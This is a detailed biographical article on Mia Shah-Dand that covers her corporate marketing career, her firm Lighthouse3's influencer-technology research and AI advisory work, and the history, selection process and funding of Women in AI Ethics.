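# Mia Shah-Dand: career in technology, Lighthouse3 and Women in AI Ethics

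## Education and corporate career before 2014

Mia Shah-Dand is a technology adviser who campaigns for recognition of women working on the ethics of artificial intelligence. She is chief executive of Lighthouse3, a research and advisory firm she founded in 2014. In 2018 she published a list called "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", which grew into the organisation Women in AI Ethics. Before founding Lighthouse3, she spent roughly a decade in marketing and social media jobs at eBay, Hewlett-Packard, Symantec and Google.

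AI ethics is the study and practice of preventing harm from AI systems. Bias is probably the most familiar harm: software that screens job applicants may mark down people from one group. Other harms are loss of privacy and a lack of accountability, where nobody has to answer for a system's damaging decision. Women in AI Ethics also treats the sharing of AI's benefits as part of the subject, and wants them to reach everyone and not "just a select few". Businesses tend to use the term "Responsible AI" for the rules and practices meant to make their own use of AI fair, safe and accountable. DeepFest, an AI conference, introduces Shah-Dand as a "Responsible AI leader". As far as her biographies show, her jobs before 2014 had nothing to do with AI. Their main connection to her later work is that they had a good deal to do with writing rules for employees who were taking up a new technology.

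She has published as both Mia Dand and Mia Shah-Dand. Her articles from 2010 and 2011 carry the byline Mia Dand, and she also spoke for HP under that name, so searches for material from her corporate years need the shorter form. The ethics institute Carnegie Council, which lists her on an advisory board, uses the longer form in *Mia Shah-Dand*. Women in AI Ethics also called her Mia Shah-Dand in a blog post about its 2020 event, but its *AI Ethics Profiles & Career Journeys* (2024) credits her as an editor under the name Mia Dand.

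Most of the evidence for Shah-Dand's education and career before 2014 comes from her. Several organisations publish biographies of her, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Carnegie Council praises her for bringing diverse stakeholders together to build programs "at the intersection of" technology, data and governance. Her own firm, Lighthouse3, has almost the same sentence on its website, so both probably use text that she supplied. Her job at HP is an exception, because people outside the company wrote about it at the time.

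### Degrees and employers

The fullest list of her qualifications and jobs is in *Mia Shah-Dand*, a profile on The Org, which publishes companies' staff charts. It lists a Bachelor of Business Administration from Portland State University and an MBA in international management from Thunderbird School of Global Management, but gives no year for either.

A second source for Shah-Dand's jobs is *Functional silos are stopping marketers from capitalising on social data*, an interview in the marketing trade publication CMO. It appeared shortly before a November conference in Australia, evidently in 2014. Its biographical details may well come from her too, but they were published within about a year of her leaving corporate work.

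| Employer | Title and duties, according to The Org | What CMO adds |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | Associate Marketing Manager; analysed how marketing programs performed | The employer's name only |
| Hewlett-Packard | Senior Manager of Digital Strategy & Governance; set up a center of excellence for social media and digital analytics | The center was HP's first for social media; she also began its first "social listening" program |
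| Symantec | Director of Digital & Social Media Analytics | She led global social media strategy |
| Google | Group Manager; led the online community support team for major products | The employer's name only |

The Symantec entries don't quite match, since one refers to analytics, or measuring what happens on social media, and the other to strategy, or deciding what the company should do there. One job could easily have covered both, or she may have changed roles.

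The Org gives no dates for any of the four posts, and no dated outside record settles their order, so it is partly guesswork. The Org describes eBay as early career experience and lists the others as Google, Symantec and HP, which would be newest first if the profile follows the usual résumé order. She would then have gone from eBay to HP, then to Symantec and finally to Google. CMO lists HP, Symantec, eBay and Google, which looks like no particular order. Shah-Dand gave a talk about her HP work on 29 March 2011, and The Org has her running Lighthouse3 from February 2014. If the résumé order is right, Symantec and Google both have to fit into the three years between, which is quick but not implausible.

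Shah-Dand worked for Hewlett-Packard, although The Org lists her employer as Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which was formed only in 2015, when Hewlett-Packard split in two. By then she had been running her own firm for over a year. The Org probably used the later name of the business she worked in, since her slides from 2011 show that she was in HP's enterprise business, which sold to companies and later took the new name.

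Her total experience is also a little unclear. According to CMO, she spent a decade helping companies like these "create and scale strategic social media programs". A decade before 2014, Facebook was just launching at a single university, and Twitter was two years away. Her eBay duties, as The Org describes them, were ordinary marketing analysis. It seems safer to read the decade as corporate work in general, with social media taking up the later part.

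By the spring of 2009 she had at least some contact with social media circles. In a list of recommended links on 8 May 2009, the blogger Procopio (2009) thanked "Mia Dand - @miad on twitter" in connection with posts from a forum on new communications, but he didn't mention an employer.

### The center of excellence at Hewlett-Packard

Around 2010, any employee at a company of HP's size could open a blog or a Twitter account and talk to customers, and many departments wanted to. If each department made its own arrangements, the company ended up with clashing rules and duplicated effort, but a central office that ran everything would have been slow and remote from the products. A center of excellence, also called "hub and spoke", is a compromise. A small central team sets the rules, trains people and shares methods that work, while the business units write the posts and answer customers day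 to day.

Shah-Dand explained HP's social media center of excellence in March 2011 at BlogWell, a conference in New York where large companies presented case studies of their social media programs. The organisers later used her talk to advertise their next event in *How HP created their social media center of excellence*, which names her as the presenter. The business newsletter SmartBrief published a short summary of the talk as *Andy's Answers*.

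Her advice began with deciding what the central team owns. At HP, SmartBrief reported, that was governance, training and education, innovation, and best practices. Getting any department to accept social media could be difficult, and she called these internal obstacles "organizational minefields". Her next step was to start where resistance was lowest, in marketing or public relations, whose staff already spoke to the public as part of their jobs. The team then trained and encouraged employees more widely to deal with customers directly.

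She reported that blogging and social media activity by employees had risen tenfold, and that visits to HP's website from social networking sites such as Facebook had doubled. Her slides listed a community of 350+, presumably HP staff who took part.

These figures are hard to interpret because the summary has neither a starting number nor a period. A tenfold rise could mean going from 20 posts a month to 200, or from 2,000 to 20,000. It is also unclear what counted as activity. The starting number was certainly not zero, since in August 2008 the blogger karensnyd (2008) wrote that HP already had a published code of conduct for bloggers and a "Core Community Council" that approved applications to start a blog. The council did not monitor bloggers after approval, so HP may not have had a good count of their output from before the center existed.

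SmartBrief credits the increase to HP's encouragement and training, but social networks were growing very quickly then, and a company that did nothing would probably have seen more visits from them as well. Some business units must have joined the program before others, so HP could have compared the early ones with the late ones to get at least a rough idea of what the training achieved. If HP made such a comparison, the published summary does not include it.

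The two growth figures are also less flattering together than separately. If they cover the same period, employee activity grew tenfold while visits only doubled, so the average piece of activity was associated with about a fifth as many visits as before. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a support forum can help customers without sending anyone to a sales page, but the tenfold figure measures effort, not benefit. Shah-Dand seems to have understood the difficulty of measuring benefit. Three years later she told CMO that linking social media to business returns was "still in its infancy".

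The claim that this was HP's first social media center of excellence is plausible, and two outside notices confirm that she presented it. How much of it she built herself is less certain, because neither notice describes her team or her superiors. HP already had central rules and an approval body by 2008, so she had something to build on. According to karensnyd, HP did not follow up on blogs at that time once it had approved them. The center seems to have mainly added training and shared methods.

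### Rules and experts in her articles of 2010 and 2011

Shah-Dand was also writing about the same problems for other marketers. *Mia Dand*, her author page on the trade site Social Media Today, lists eleven articles between 22 January 2010 and 12 September 2011, nine of them from the first year. Several overlap with her HP work. One is about setting up a social media department, and two are about "listening", the marketing term for tracking what people post about a company.

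Her piece on governance is the most useful for understanding her later career. When companies were hurrying to adopt social media policies, Dand (2010) argued in *What is Social Media Governance and 5 Key Elements of a Successful Model* that a policy alone was not enough. A policy sets out how employees should behave on social media. She defined governance more broadly, as the policies, guidelines, processes and teaching materials that together enable employees to behave that way.

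Her model has five elements. First, the company defines which channels the rules cover, since it may want one set for internal communities and another for public ones. Second, it decides how often to revise the rules and how employees can contribute, because the technology changes too fast for a document to stay accurate. Third, it sets branding guidelines so that an official Twitter page looks like it belongs to the same company as the website. Fourth, it trains employees. She pointed out that support and public relations staff used to handle complaints, but on social media an unprepared salesperson might face an angry customer. Fifth, it creates a process for approving accounts and a plan for handing them over, because otherwise an employee who resigns can leave the company locked out of its own popular Facebook page.

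Shah-Dand was notably permissive. She "highly recommended" letting everyone take part, and reserved formal approval mainly for official accounts. She ends the article by telling companies to equip their employees "rather than policing" them. Her approach was close to HP's existing culture of trusting employees, but she added preparation and upkeep. When asked about the risks of employee blogs in 2008, Tac Anderson of HP had told karensnyd, "We hire the right people and we let them do their job".

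The model has gaps that matter more in view of her later work. She did not discuss what should happen when someone breaks the rules, or who would notice. She wanted to help employees and to protect mostly the brand's interests. She did not raise the privacy of customers whose posts a company collects, although listening was one of her regular subjects. By 2014 she had addressed it, at least as a matter of compliance, telling CMO that companies must manage and secure social data in line with privacy rules. AI ethics, by contrast, starts with the people a system may harm. The governance article is therefore a forerunner of her later work much more in its methods, which include regular revision, training and named responsibilities, than in its concerns.

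Her interest in expertise goes back just as far. On 6 May 2010 she published "How to: Demystify the Social Media Expert Myth". A title is weak evidence, but this one shows her questioning the "expert" label long before she objected to narrow ideas of who counts as an expert on AI. Less than a year later she was on stage explaining social media to other companies, so she presumably didn't object to knowledge itself. Some of her other titles have the same wary tone. In one she asks whether advertising on Facebook is "really effective", and the last of the eleven is "The Inconvenient Truth About Social Media".

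### Her account of barriers in the industry

None of the eleven titles mentions gender, race or class. Shah-Dand later spoke about these publicly, for example in a September 2022 interview, Nordic Engineers' *Introducing Mia Dand, founder of Women in AI Ethics*. She said that, as an immigrant and a woman of color, she had run into barriers in a field dominated by men. Her background was not a privileged one either, and nobody in her family had earned a master's degree before her. She said these barriers were why she puts so much effort into her work.

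She also described how she thinks the exclusion works. In her view, the industry dismisses what people learn from lives unlike those of its typical engineers, and it undervalues training in other disciplines. She thinks women's work gets overlooked or credited to men because people assume men are the experts. She had two business degrees and a career in marketing, so she had reason to notice the low value placed on other disciplines as well as the other problems.

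She did not name an employer, an incident or a date, so nobody can tie the account to eBay, HP, Symantec or Google, or test it against what colleagues remember. She gave this account of her own experience at least eight years after she left corporate employment. Her silence on the subject in 2010 and 2011 is weak evidence against it, because she was writing for a marketing audience and was on HP's staff for at least part of that time. Few people in that position would publish complaints about the industry.

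## Lighthouse3 from marketing research to advice on AI

Shah-Dand started Lighthouse3 in February 2014, according to The Org, the only source for the month. She named it after the lighthouses along the California coast, according to the company's website. AI had no visible part in the business at first. Her biography on Social Media Today describes a "market research and strategy consulting firm" that worked for F1000 companies, presumably the thousand largest American companies on Fortune magazine's list, in "the digital and social media space". The biography mentions a report from 2016, so she wrote it that year or later, and it may not describe her first projects. But she had just left a job in social media at large companies, so she probably began with similar work.

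### The guide to influencer marketing technology

Her best-documented research is "The CMO's Guide to Influencer Marketing Technology", written for chief marketing officers. Influencer marketing means promoting products through people with a following on social media. By 2016 a company could buy software to find, contact and pay such people and track the results, but few marketers could tell what each product did. The marketing columnist Wright gives the fullest account of the guide in *Introducing the “Influencer Marketing Technology Landscape”*, evidently from 2016.

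Lighthouse3 gave three reasons why this software was selling: more people were blocking online advertisements, companies were running more influencer campaigns and wanted proof of a return, and marketing chiefs had growing technology budgets. To support the second reason, Wright cites a Nielsen survey in which 83% of respondents trusted recommendations from people they knew, while 42% trusted online banner ads. This is fairly weak support, because the 83% figure is about people the respondents knew, not paid influencers.

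The guide drew a similar distinction between brand advocates and influencers. An advocate already likes the brand and is usually unpaid, apart from perks such as coupons. An influencer may like, dislike or have no opinion of the brand, and often expects a fee. The two need different software. A platform for influencers typically includes a sheet of their rates, while a platform for advocates has game-like features to keep them interested.

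To decide whether a product was really an influencer platform, Lighthouse3 checked for five capabilities:

1. **Discover:** find influencers by topic, audience or online statistics.
2. **Connect:** contact them through the platform, for example by email.
3. **Engage (unpaid):** manage unpaid work such as a blog post.
4. **Recruit (paid):** manage paid work such as a speech, including the budget.
5. **Measure:** analyse performance, for example with a calculator for return on investment.

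Lighthouse3 looked at 133 vendors, and only 27% of them could do all five, as Digiday's *‘Dashboards are not real technologies’* reported. That would be about 36 companies. Wright doesn't give the percentage, but the numbers he gives for tools in each of the guide's five categories suggest where it came from: 17 for discovering influencers, 6 for outreach to them, 38 for "influencer marketing" in the full sense, 66 for customer advocacy and 14 for employee advocacy.

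These numbers add up to 141, eight more than the number of vendors. Wright refers to "tools" when he counts each category but "vendors" when he gives the total, so the most likely explanation is that some vendors appear twice because they sold two products. He also writes that tools in the category of 38 typically had all five capabilities. Thirty-eight is 27% of 141, but 29% of 133. Lighthouse3 therefore probably calculated the share of tools, which had become a share of companies by the time it appeared in Digiday's article.

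A much bigger problem than the difference of two percentage points is that 80 of the 141 tools were for advocacy. Those tools help employees share company news, so they don't particularly need features for recruiting paid influencers. Of the other 61 tools, which were for influencer marketing, 38 (62%) had all five capabilities, at least on paper. Digiday's "mere 27 percent" therefore makes the market look considerably worse than it would have looked to a marketer shopping specifically for influencer software. The figure may also follow partly from the sorting, if Lighthouse3 used the five capabilities to decide which tools belonged in the full category.

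"On paper" matters here because neither article describes any testing. Wright's examples of the capabilities are features, such as a reporting dashboard, and a vendor's dashboard can report the wrong thing. Shah-Dand, who told Digiday that "dashboards are not real technologies," seems to have thought that many vendors had dashboards like this.

Some buyers had similar complaints. Mike Dossett of the advertising agency RPA told Digiday that RPA had worked with more than a dozen influencer vendors in a year without finding one that suited the whole agency. Chris Tuff of 22squared, another agency, found that most vendors couldn't accurately report the size and quality of an audience. The head of one vendor, TapInfluence, went further than Shah-Dand and described many of her competitors as spreadsheets with a user interface on top.

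Dossett also gave an explanation that the five capabilities do not cover. Dozens of vendors might loosely represent the same influencer without exclusive rights, so each vendor arranged contracts and prices in its own way and much of the work stayed manual. Better software alone would not fix that. Still, the software had satisfied users. Joey-lyn Addesa of the agency Mindshare said a campaign that took about a year and a half to start in 2006 now took weeks. Shah-Dand's remark about dashboards was a good warning to buyers but too sweeping as a description of what they were getting.

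### Her case for an independent analyst

Shah-Dand argued that large research firms had overlooked influencer technology because the market was "not big enough" for them. Most information therefore came from influencers or vendors, who all had something to sell. She offered her report as an "unbiased and objective perspective".

The argument is sound but limited. Vendors' brochures mainly show buyers how the vendors want to look, so a common list of capabilities is an improvement. Lighthouse3 gave the guide away in exchange for an email address, and neither Wright nor Digiday mentions any payment from vendors. But the firm had its own interest, since it sold strategy advice to large companies and a confusing market is good for that business. It also relied on vendors for some of its facts. The guide's funding total of nearly $240 million came from the 35 of 61 influencer vendors that reported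 a figure, an average of roughly $7 million each. The other 26 vendors' funding is unknown.

Her biography on Social Media Today calls the guide the "first definitive report" on its subject. Wright was more cautious and put Lighthouse3 "among the first" to try to explain the market. O'Reilly's *Social Business Strategy for Influencers and Employee Advocates*, a chapter of the marketing book *Digital Sense*, later covered the guide. The chapter repeats several of Wright's sentences almost word for word, so it is not an independent assessment of the guide's quality.

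Lighthouse3 also produced a new edition, which Dand introduced in *Your Ultimate Guide to Influencer Technology & Trends for 2017* as part of an annual series. The edition had an updated map of the market, the best-funded platforms, notable acquisitions and trends for the year. She also promised "unique voices from minority founders/CEOs" in this and future reports, so the firm's research already included an interest in who gets heard in technology while it was still about marketing.

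### The turn to AI

Lighthouse3's earliest dated work on AI, *12 Amazing Women in AI and Ethics to Follow in 2018*, appeared on its blog on 19 February 2018. It was the forerunner of the list of 100 that October. The introduction mentions biased algorithms, "killer" robots and the possibility of sentient machines. The rest is a set of short profiles, with no research comparable to the influencer guide's. One of the twelve women, Rumman Chowdhury, was already advising companies on ethical AI at the consultancy Accenture, so Shah-Dand could see that businesses had begun to pay for such advice.

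Lighthouse3 itself changed its description more slowly than its blog:

| Date | Source | Kind of firm | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Wright | Market research and strategy consulting | San Francisco |
| February 2018 | Lighthouse3, blog | Strategic research and advisory; digital and emerging technologies | San Francisco Bay Area |
| October 2018 | Lighthouse3, blog | The same | San Francisco Bay Area |
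| About 2020 | Women in AI Ethics | Emerging technology research and advisory | Oakland, California |
| Undated, after 2018 | Carnegie Council | Research and advisory; responsible innovation, including AI | Oakland, California |
| 2025 | DeepFest | Technology advisory; responsible adoption of AI | New York and California |
| Current website | Lighthouse3 | Technology research and advisory | California |

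By February 2018, the description no longer mentioned "social media", but "AI" had not yet replaced it. The general term "emerging technologies" covered both. Her author note that month credited her with "digital/emerging tech programs" at her former employers, and by October this had become "emerging technology programs". Social media was an emerging technology when she worked on it at HP, but someone who read the October note at the end of a list of AI ethicists could easily have assumed that the programs involved AI.

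None of these descriptions gives her reason for the change. Her experience of writing rules for a new technology was still useful, but setting rules for employees' Twitter accounts doesn't by itself qualify anyone to judge whether a hiring algorithm is fair. The firm's public work on AI from 2018 is about the experts in the field. The blog's tag for artificial intelligence has only two posts, both about her lists of women, but the October 2018 list isn't filed under it, so there may be other posts on AI.

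The different locations given for Lighthouse3 may be compatible. Oakland is across the bay from San Francisco, and "San Francisco" in 2016 may have been shorthand for the area, although the firm could also have moved. New York appears only in the 2025 biography, which also mentions Shah-Dand's teaching in Brooklyn. None of the locations comes with a street address, so "New York and California" could mean two offices or just the two places where she works.

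### What the firm sells now

Lighthouse3 now aims its services at medium-sized and large companies in technology, financial services and cybersecurity. It runs workshops for mixed teams, with a focus on staff in human resources, finance, risk, compliance and legal departments. This audience is a sensible choice because these employees often have to approve an AI system, or answer for it afterwards, without the technical training to question the vendor's claims.

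Lighthouse3's shorter projects are workshops, surveys of the people a technology affects, and strategy work. Longer projects can cover a technology from purchase to retirement. Lighthouse3 helps a company write the request for proposals, in which the company describes its needs and invites bids from vendors. It then helps choose the vendor, train the users, set the rules and shut down the old system.

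The home page divides the work into three stages. In "Ideate", the firm explains what AI can and can't do and helps the client decide "whether to AI or not to AI". "Implement" adds governance checks and user training to the launch. In "Optimize", a "proprietary performance management solution" gives managers real-time results and recommendations. Lighthouse3 also wants the work to be informed by the views of "impacted users and communities", which Shah-Dand's 2010 model of social media governance had left out.

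The performance product is hard to judge because the home page has no list of what it measures and no example of a recommendation. In 2016 Shah-Dand wanted buyers to check a platform against specific capabilities before trusting its dashboard, and a buyer would need the same kind of detail here.

Lighthouse3's page for smaller companies reads much more like a vendor's brochure than its home page does, which warns about AI hype. *Startups & SME*, which is undated but mentions generative AI, offers to turn a client's customer service into "a powerhouse of efficiency and satisfaction". It advertises AI strategy, integration with existing systems, automation that cuts costs, and "intelligent assistants" that talk to customers and analyse their mood. Lighthouse3 promises that its automation service will put data privacy and ethical use first, but the page doesn't explain how. The page also doesn't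 discuss what happens to customer service staff whose work the software takes over, although Women in AI Ethics, which Lighthouse3 helps to fund, treats job losses from automation as an ethical issue.

The firm's independence is also less clear than it was in 2016. It now hosts workshops, podcasts and webinars with large technology companies and startups, and creates content with "industry leaders", while also helping clients choose vendors. Many advisory firms do both, and there is no evidence that a partner has influenced Lighthouse3's advice. But a client paying for help with vendor selection would want to know which candidates were also partners, and the website's description of these partnerships does not name any partners.

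### Clients, staff and published work

Lighthouse3's clients cannot be identified from its service descriptions or from the biographies at Carnegie Council and DeepFest. The large companies named in Shah-Dand's author notes were her employers, and there is no evidence that any of them later hired her firm. Consultants often have to keep clients' names confidential, but the firm's home page and its page for startups don't have even an anonymous case study describing the problem, the advice and the result.

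The size of the firm is just as unclear. Wright wrote of "the Lighthouse3 team" in 2016, which suggests that Shah-Dand had help with the influencer guide, but he named only her, as principal analyst. Digiday called her the chief executive. Her holding both jobs suggests a small firm, perhaps one that hires freelancers for larger projects, and the firm's description of itself names only her.

Lighthouse3 has also published no AI research comparable to its influencer guide. The guide had a defined market, a count of vendors and a test that outsiders could dispute, whatever the faults of the 27% figure. The firm describes its AI services but has published no comparison of AI products and no measured results from a client. It may well do good work in private, but its marketing research is much easier to assess than its advice on AI.

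## Women in AI Ethics since 2018

Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) grew out of Shah-Dand's two 2018 lists. The twelve women on the February list worked on different problems. Joy Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in machine learning. AJung Moon, a roboticist, sat on an international panel on regulating autonomous weapons, and Kay Firth-Butterfield, a barrister, was in charge of AI at the World Economic Forum. Few of the twelve were obscure. Lighthouse3 wrote that Kate Crawford, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, "needs little introduction". WAIE later put seven of the twelve in its Hall of Fame.

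Shah-Dand asked readers for more names, and on 30 October 2018 she published the first list of 100. In *100 Women in AI Ethics* (Dand, 2018), she repeated the February warning about "killer" robots and asked readers to support the women's work towards "safe, beneficial AI". That phrase was common among AI safety researchers, who study how to keep powerful systems under human control. The list included Rosie Campbell, assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley, which announced her inclusion on 31 October (CHAI, 2018). Number 53 was Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, whose work truth commissions and international tribunals have used. People in AI ethics and AI safety have often argued over whether present or future harms deserve more attention, but the first list included both groups.

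Shah-Dand usually says she made the list because she was tired of hearing event organisers and hiring managers excuse their lack of women by saying "We don't know any qualified women", according to Women in AI Ethics' *5 Year Impact Report* (2024). Northeastern University's *Tina Eliassi-Rad Was Named One of the 100 Most Brilliant Women*, an article about one of the women on the list, reports much the same explanation from Shah-Dand. The October 2018 introduction argues from the dangers of AI instead, so hiring may have become her main reason a little later. A list of a hundred names is a good reply to the excuse, though it probably has less effect on people who don't want to look for qualified women.

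Shah-Dand told Nordic Engineers that the first list surprised people, who hadn't realised how many women were doing this work. The women themselves were grateful, she said, because nobody had taken the time to acknowledge them before.

### From a list to an organisation

Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) held its first gatherings in 2019, at Oxford and in Silicon Valley. In 2020 it opened a free online directory for recruiters and conference organisers, which could list far more than a hundred people and included non-binary experts. WAIE divides the field into six areas: the safety of commercial systems; digital and physical safety, which still includes autonomous weapons; fairness and accountability; privacy and data rights; the effect of automation on people's roles and rights; and society and sustainability.

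WAIE also started a mentoring pilot in 2020, with support from Lighthouse3, because the pandemic had left many women without help from their employers or universities. About 130 people from 23 countries took part. The Women in AI Ethics report names 28 mentors, so if the 130 includes them, each had three or four mentees. Many participants had lost a job, an internship or an academic opportunity because of Covid-19. Mentees from non-technical fields particularly valued mentors who shared that background.

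The pilot does not seem to have led to a second round by 2023, since WAIE reports 130 mentoring participants over its first five years, the same number as in the pilot. The pilot's warmest testimonial ("an absolute game changer") may be sincere, but it is not independent, because it comes from Volha Litvinets, who was also WAIE's regional leader for Russia.

On 27 August 2020 WAIE ran a twelve-hour online event, with sessions on Africa, Europe, Latin America and Asia-Pacific. Microsoft hosted the evening part, including a workshop on predicting the harm a product might do. The programme, Lighthouse3's *Women in AI Ethics Annual Event 2020* (2020), also introduced a project to write more Wikipedia biographies, because only 33 of the 100 women on the list had one. WAIE could have repeated this count each year to track progress, but its five-year report has no later figure.

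Shah-Dand's guest for the main morning conversation was Timnit Gebru, a Google researcher whose work had exposed racial bias in facial analysis software. Fourteen weeks later Google forced Gebru out, after a long disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models, as MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against her dismissal.

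WAIE was preparing its year-end summit at the time. Shah-Dand responded with a post titled "We Stand With Timnit", and wrote on the Women in AI Ethics blog that when planning began she "never imagined" Gebru's firing would be a topic. The case shows a limit of WAIE's focus on recognition. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and was already one of the best-known people in the field, so more recognition would probably not have saved her job.

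Two more summits followed in 2021. The Mozilla Foundation sponsored "Rethink AI", which dealt with tools for ethical AI, on 25 May. The Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, co-sponsored the annual summit on 2 December. WAIE's timeline dates its first support from foundations to 2022, which is evidently too late unless it counts only grants and not event sponsorship.

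The timeline also wrongly dates WAIE's partnership with the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) to 2021. The same report reproduces the announcement with a link dated 28 June 2022, and FCAI's *Diverse pathways to ethical and inclusive tech futures* (2022) also gives 2022 as the start. HIIT, another Finnish institute, published the announcement as *FCAI and Women in AI Ethics team up*. The announced plans were to add more Nordic names to the directory and to offer joint workshops and mentoring. Teemu Roos, the Helsinki professor who spoke for FCAI in the announcement, was also on WAIE's board.

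That autumn Shah-Dand joined Roos and four others on a panel in Helsinki. FCAI quoted her as saying that many women in AI work behind the scenes "but nobody cares because it's not making millions". WAIE has not published how many Nordic experts joined the directory through the partnership.

WAIE's other project of 2022 was "I Am the Future of AI", a series of career stories about women and non-binary people in the field. WAIE held a launch event on 8 March, International Women's Day, and started the main campaign in August with money from Ford and Omidyar. To explain why the project was needed, Shah-Dand described typing "computer scientist", "data scientist" and "expert" into a small public image generator, which produced blurry images of white men every time. Three prompts are too few to test the generator, but they illustrate her point about who people picture as an expert. WAIE had collected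 more than 40 stories by June 2023, and it published a selection as a booklet in 2024.

WAIE's later events were mostly for a wider audience. In 2023 it began free AI classes at public libraries. In March 2024 it hosted a conversation with Congresswoman Yvette Clarke about AI-generated threats to women and democracy. It also hosted an evening of author talks that month, which Brooklyn Public Library advertised in *Beyond the AI Hype*. A summit on responsible AI followed in October. On 28 March 2025 WAIE held its first online book festival. Women in AI Ethics' *AI Ethics Book Festival* (2025) lists the philosophers Shannon Vallor and Helen Nissenbaum in the programme.

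### How the committee chooses the 100 list

WAIE's website has seven editions of the list, labelled 2019 to 2025. The October 2018 list is presumably the one labelled "2019", since WAIE also labelled later editions with the coming year. For example, it announced the 2022 list in December 2021 and the 2023 list in December 2022.

A volunteer committee selects the women on the list. For the 2024 list, women could nominate themselves, paid no fee and needed no references. The committee tries to choose 100 new people each year and, according to Women in AI Ethics, ignores follower counts. This is a change from 2018, when CHAI understood the list as women "to follow on social media". Members also used translation tools to read work in other languages, to give candidates who don't publish in English a fairer chance.

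The 2025 criteria required candidates to identify as women (trans women included), work mainly on AI ethics, and promote both responsible AI and diversity. Women in AI Ethics gave priority to groups it considers underrepresented by race, disability, sexuality, religion, age over 40, immigrant status, poverty or region. Anyone outside the United States qualifies by region. The rules don't cover how the committee compares candidates from different fields, such as law and anthropology.

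In 2024, nearly 40% of the list came from non-Western countries, including 13% from Africa. Almost 45% described themselves as Black or women of color, and 22% were over 40. The committee started from 600 entries in the directory. For 2025 it reviewed 800 nominations, according to Hausfeld's *Giulia Trojano recognised in the 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics™ 2025*, a law firm's notice about one of its own lawyers, which probably repeats WAIE's figure. That would mean one place for every eight nominations. The committee had eight members, including Shah-Dand, and 25 days in January, so each member would have had about 100 nominations to read even if each nomination had only one reader.

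Committee members can't be on the list, which prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, but the rule does not cover WAIE's other volunteers. WAIE's published 2022 list includes Chhavi Chauhan and Ayushi Tandon, who were both regional leaders for the group, and two more regional leaders were among that year's 20 "rising stars". They may have deserved their places, since people who volunteer for an AI ethics group tend to work on AI ethics. But the committee knows volunteers much better than strangers, and WAIE could easily add a rule making regional leaders wait until they had left.

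In the Women in AI Ethics report, Shah-Dand wrote that lists suffer from self-selection bias and "are outdated as soon as they are announced", and that every new edition makes the organisers question whether the world needs another one. Self-selection is the more serious problem for this list. WAIE aims to find "hidden figures", but a woman can nominate herself only if she has heard of WAIE and feels confident enough to apply. Nominations from other people and the committee's search of the directory help somewhat, though the directory has a similar bias.

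Shah-Dand's main reason for continuing the list is that organisers keep asking WAIE to introduce them to the same few famous women. She thinks many of them don't know of anyone else, and a hundred new names each year spread the attention more widely. This is a reasonable argument for an imperfect list. The directory is probably a better way to keep information up to date, since WAIE can correct an entry at any time.

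### Legal form and funders

WAIE operates under the fiscal sponsorship of Social Good Fund, a California charity that holds the project's money and provides its legal status, since WAIE is not a registered charity itself. The Fund supports more than 500 projects, according to its handbook. Donors give to the Fund and can deduct the gift from their taxes, while WAIE avoids having to set up and run its own charity. If a project moves to another charity, the Fund sends on the remaining money, according to its *Terminating Your Sponsorship Agreement*. If the project closes, any equipment it bought stays with the Fund.

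Social Good Fund's sponsorship of WAIE came after the list. In August 2020 Lighthouse3 still described WAIE as its own "global initiative", and by December 2021 WAIE was naming Social Good Fund as its sponsor. Outside accounts differ. McGill University's *Having Tough Conversations About AI Ethics* describes the list as an award from Lighthouse3, while Robinson (2022), in *100 Women Making AI Ethical and Accessible*, wrote for the University of Maryland that Social Good Fund sponsors it. Both are partly right, because Social Good Fund, a charity, holds the donations, while the copyright notice on WAIE's website still names Lighthouse3, Shah-Dand's company.

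WAIE's report lists seven funders and sponsors: the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Mozilla Foundation, Microsoft, Lighthouse3 and two AI software companies, Dataiku and Fiddler AI. WAIE also thanks 22 smaller donors, five of whom have been WAIE advisers. The report doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell which funders contributed most. WAIE criticises the technology industry and also takes money from it, as many groups in this field do. There is no evidence that a sponsor influenced a list or an event, but this would be easier to judge if WAIE published the amounts.

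The Fund's published tax totals combine all its projects, so they don't show the finances of any single one. The sponsor itself is active. It took in $62.0 million in 2024 and spent $70.7 million, according to ProPublica's *Social Good Fund Inc*. It ended the year with net assets of about $61 million, enough to cover an annual loss of $8.7 million for several years.

### The April 2024 "resignation"

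In an April Fools' post on 1 April 2024, Shah-Dand announced that she was stepping down and would hand WAIE over to "a well-rested cis white man". Women in AI Ethics' *I am giving up* describes the ideal candidate as good at soundbites, comfortable in the middle of every ethical issue and profiled in The New York Times, and calls experience of the problems "a nice-to-have". It adds that an AI agent will answer questions during the transition.

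The post is satire, and Shah-Dand did not resign. She signed the five-year report as founder the next month and sat on the committee for the 2025 list. But WAIE's blog dates the post 2 April rather than 1 April, so a reader who stops before the postscript could easily mistake it for a real announcement.

The complaint behind the joke is serious. She wrote that she had given the organisation "years of unpaid work" and cancelled family holidays for it, while men with the right connections "fundraise effortlessly". She also objected to people who kept demanding more of her. The post doesn't establish how unequal the funding is, because it gives no figures, and WAIE had some large backers by then. Her complaint is consistent with what she had said in earnest in Helsinki two years earlier, and with WAIE's heavy use of volunteers. The post also points to a practical risk, since WAIE depends a great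 deal on one tired founder.

### Activity and effect

Most of what WAIE reports about its first five years is a measure of activity:

| What WAIE counted, 2018–2023 | Total |
|---|---|
| Directory entries | 900+ |
| Events | 30+ |
| Event participants | 3,000+ |
| Speakers and panelists | 100+ |
| Mentoring participants | 130 |
| Article views | 28,000+ |

These are respectable numbers for a volunteer group. The events drew about 100 people each on average, although people who attended several may have been counted more than once. One statistic for the directory, "100% Global Representation", has no clear meaning.

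The totals don't show whether employers hired more women or conferences invited more of them, which was the goal. The report says, without giving a figure, that a growing number of women in the field are getting invitations from the media and lawmakers. Interest in AI ethics grew so much after 2018 that many of those invitations would probably have come without WAIE. The directory's best-documented user is WAIE itself, which chose speakers from it for the August 2020 event and searched it for the 2024 list.

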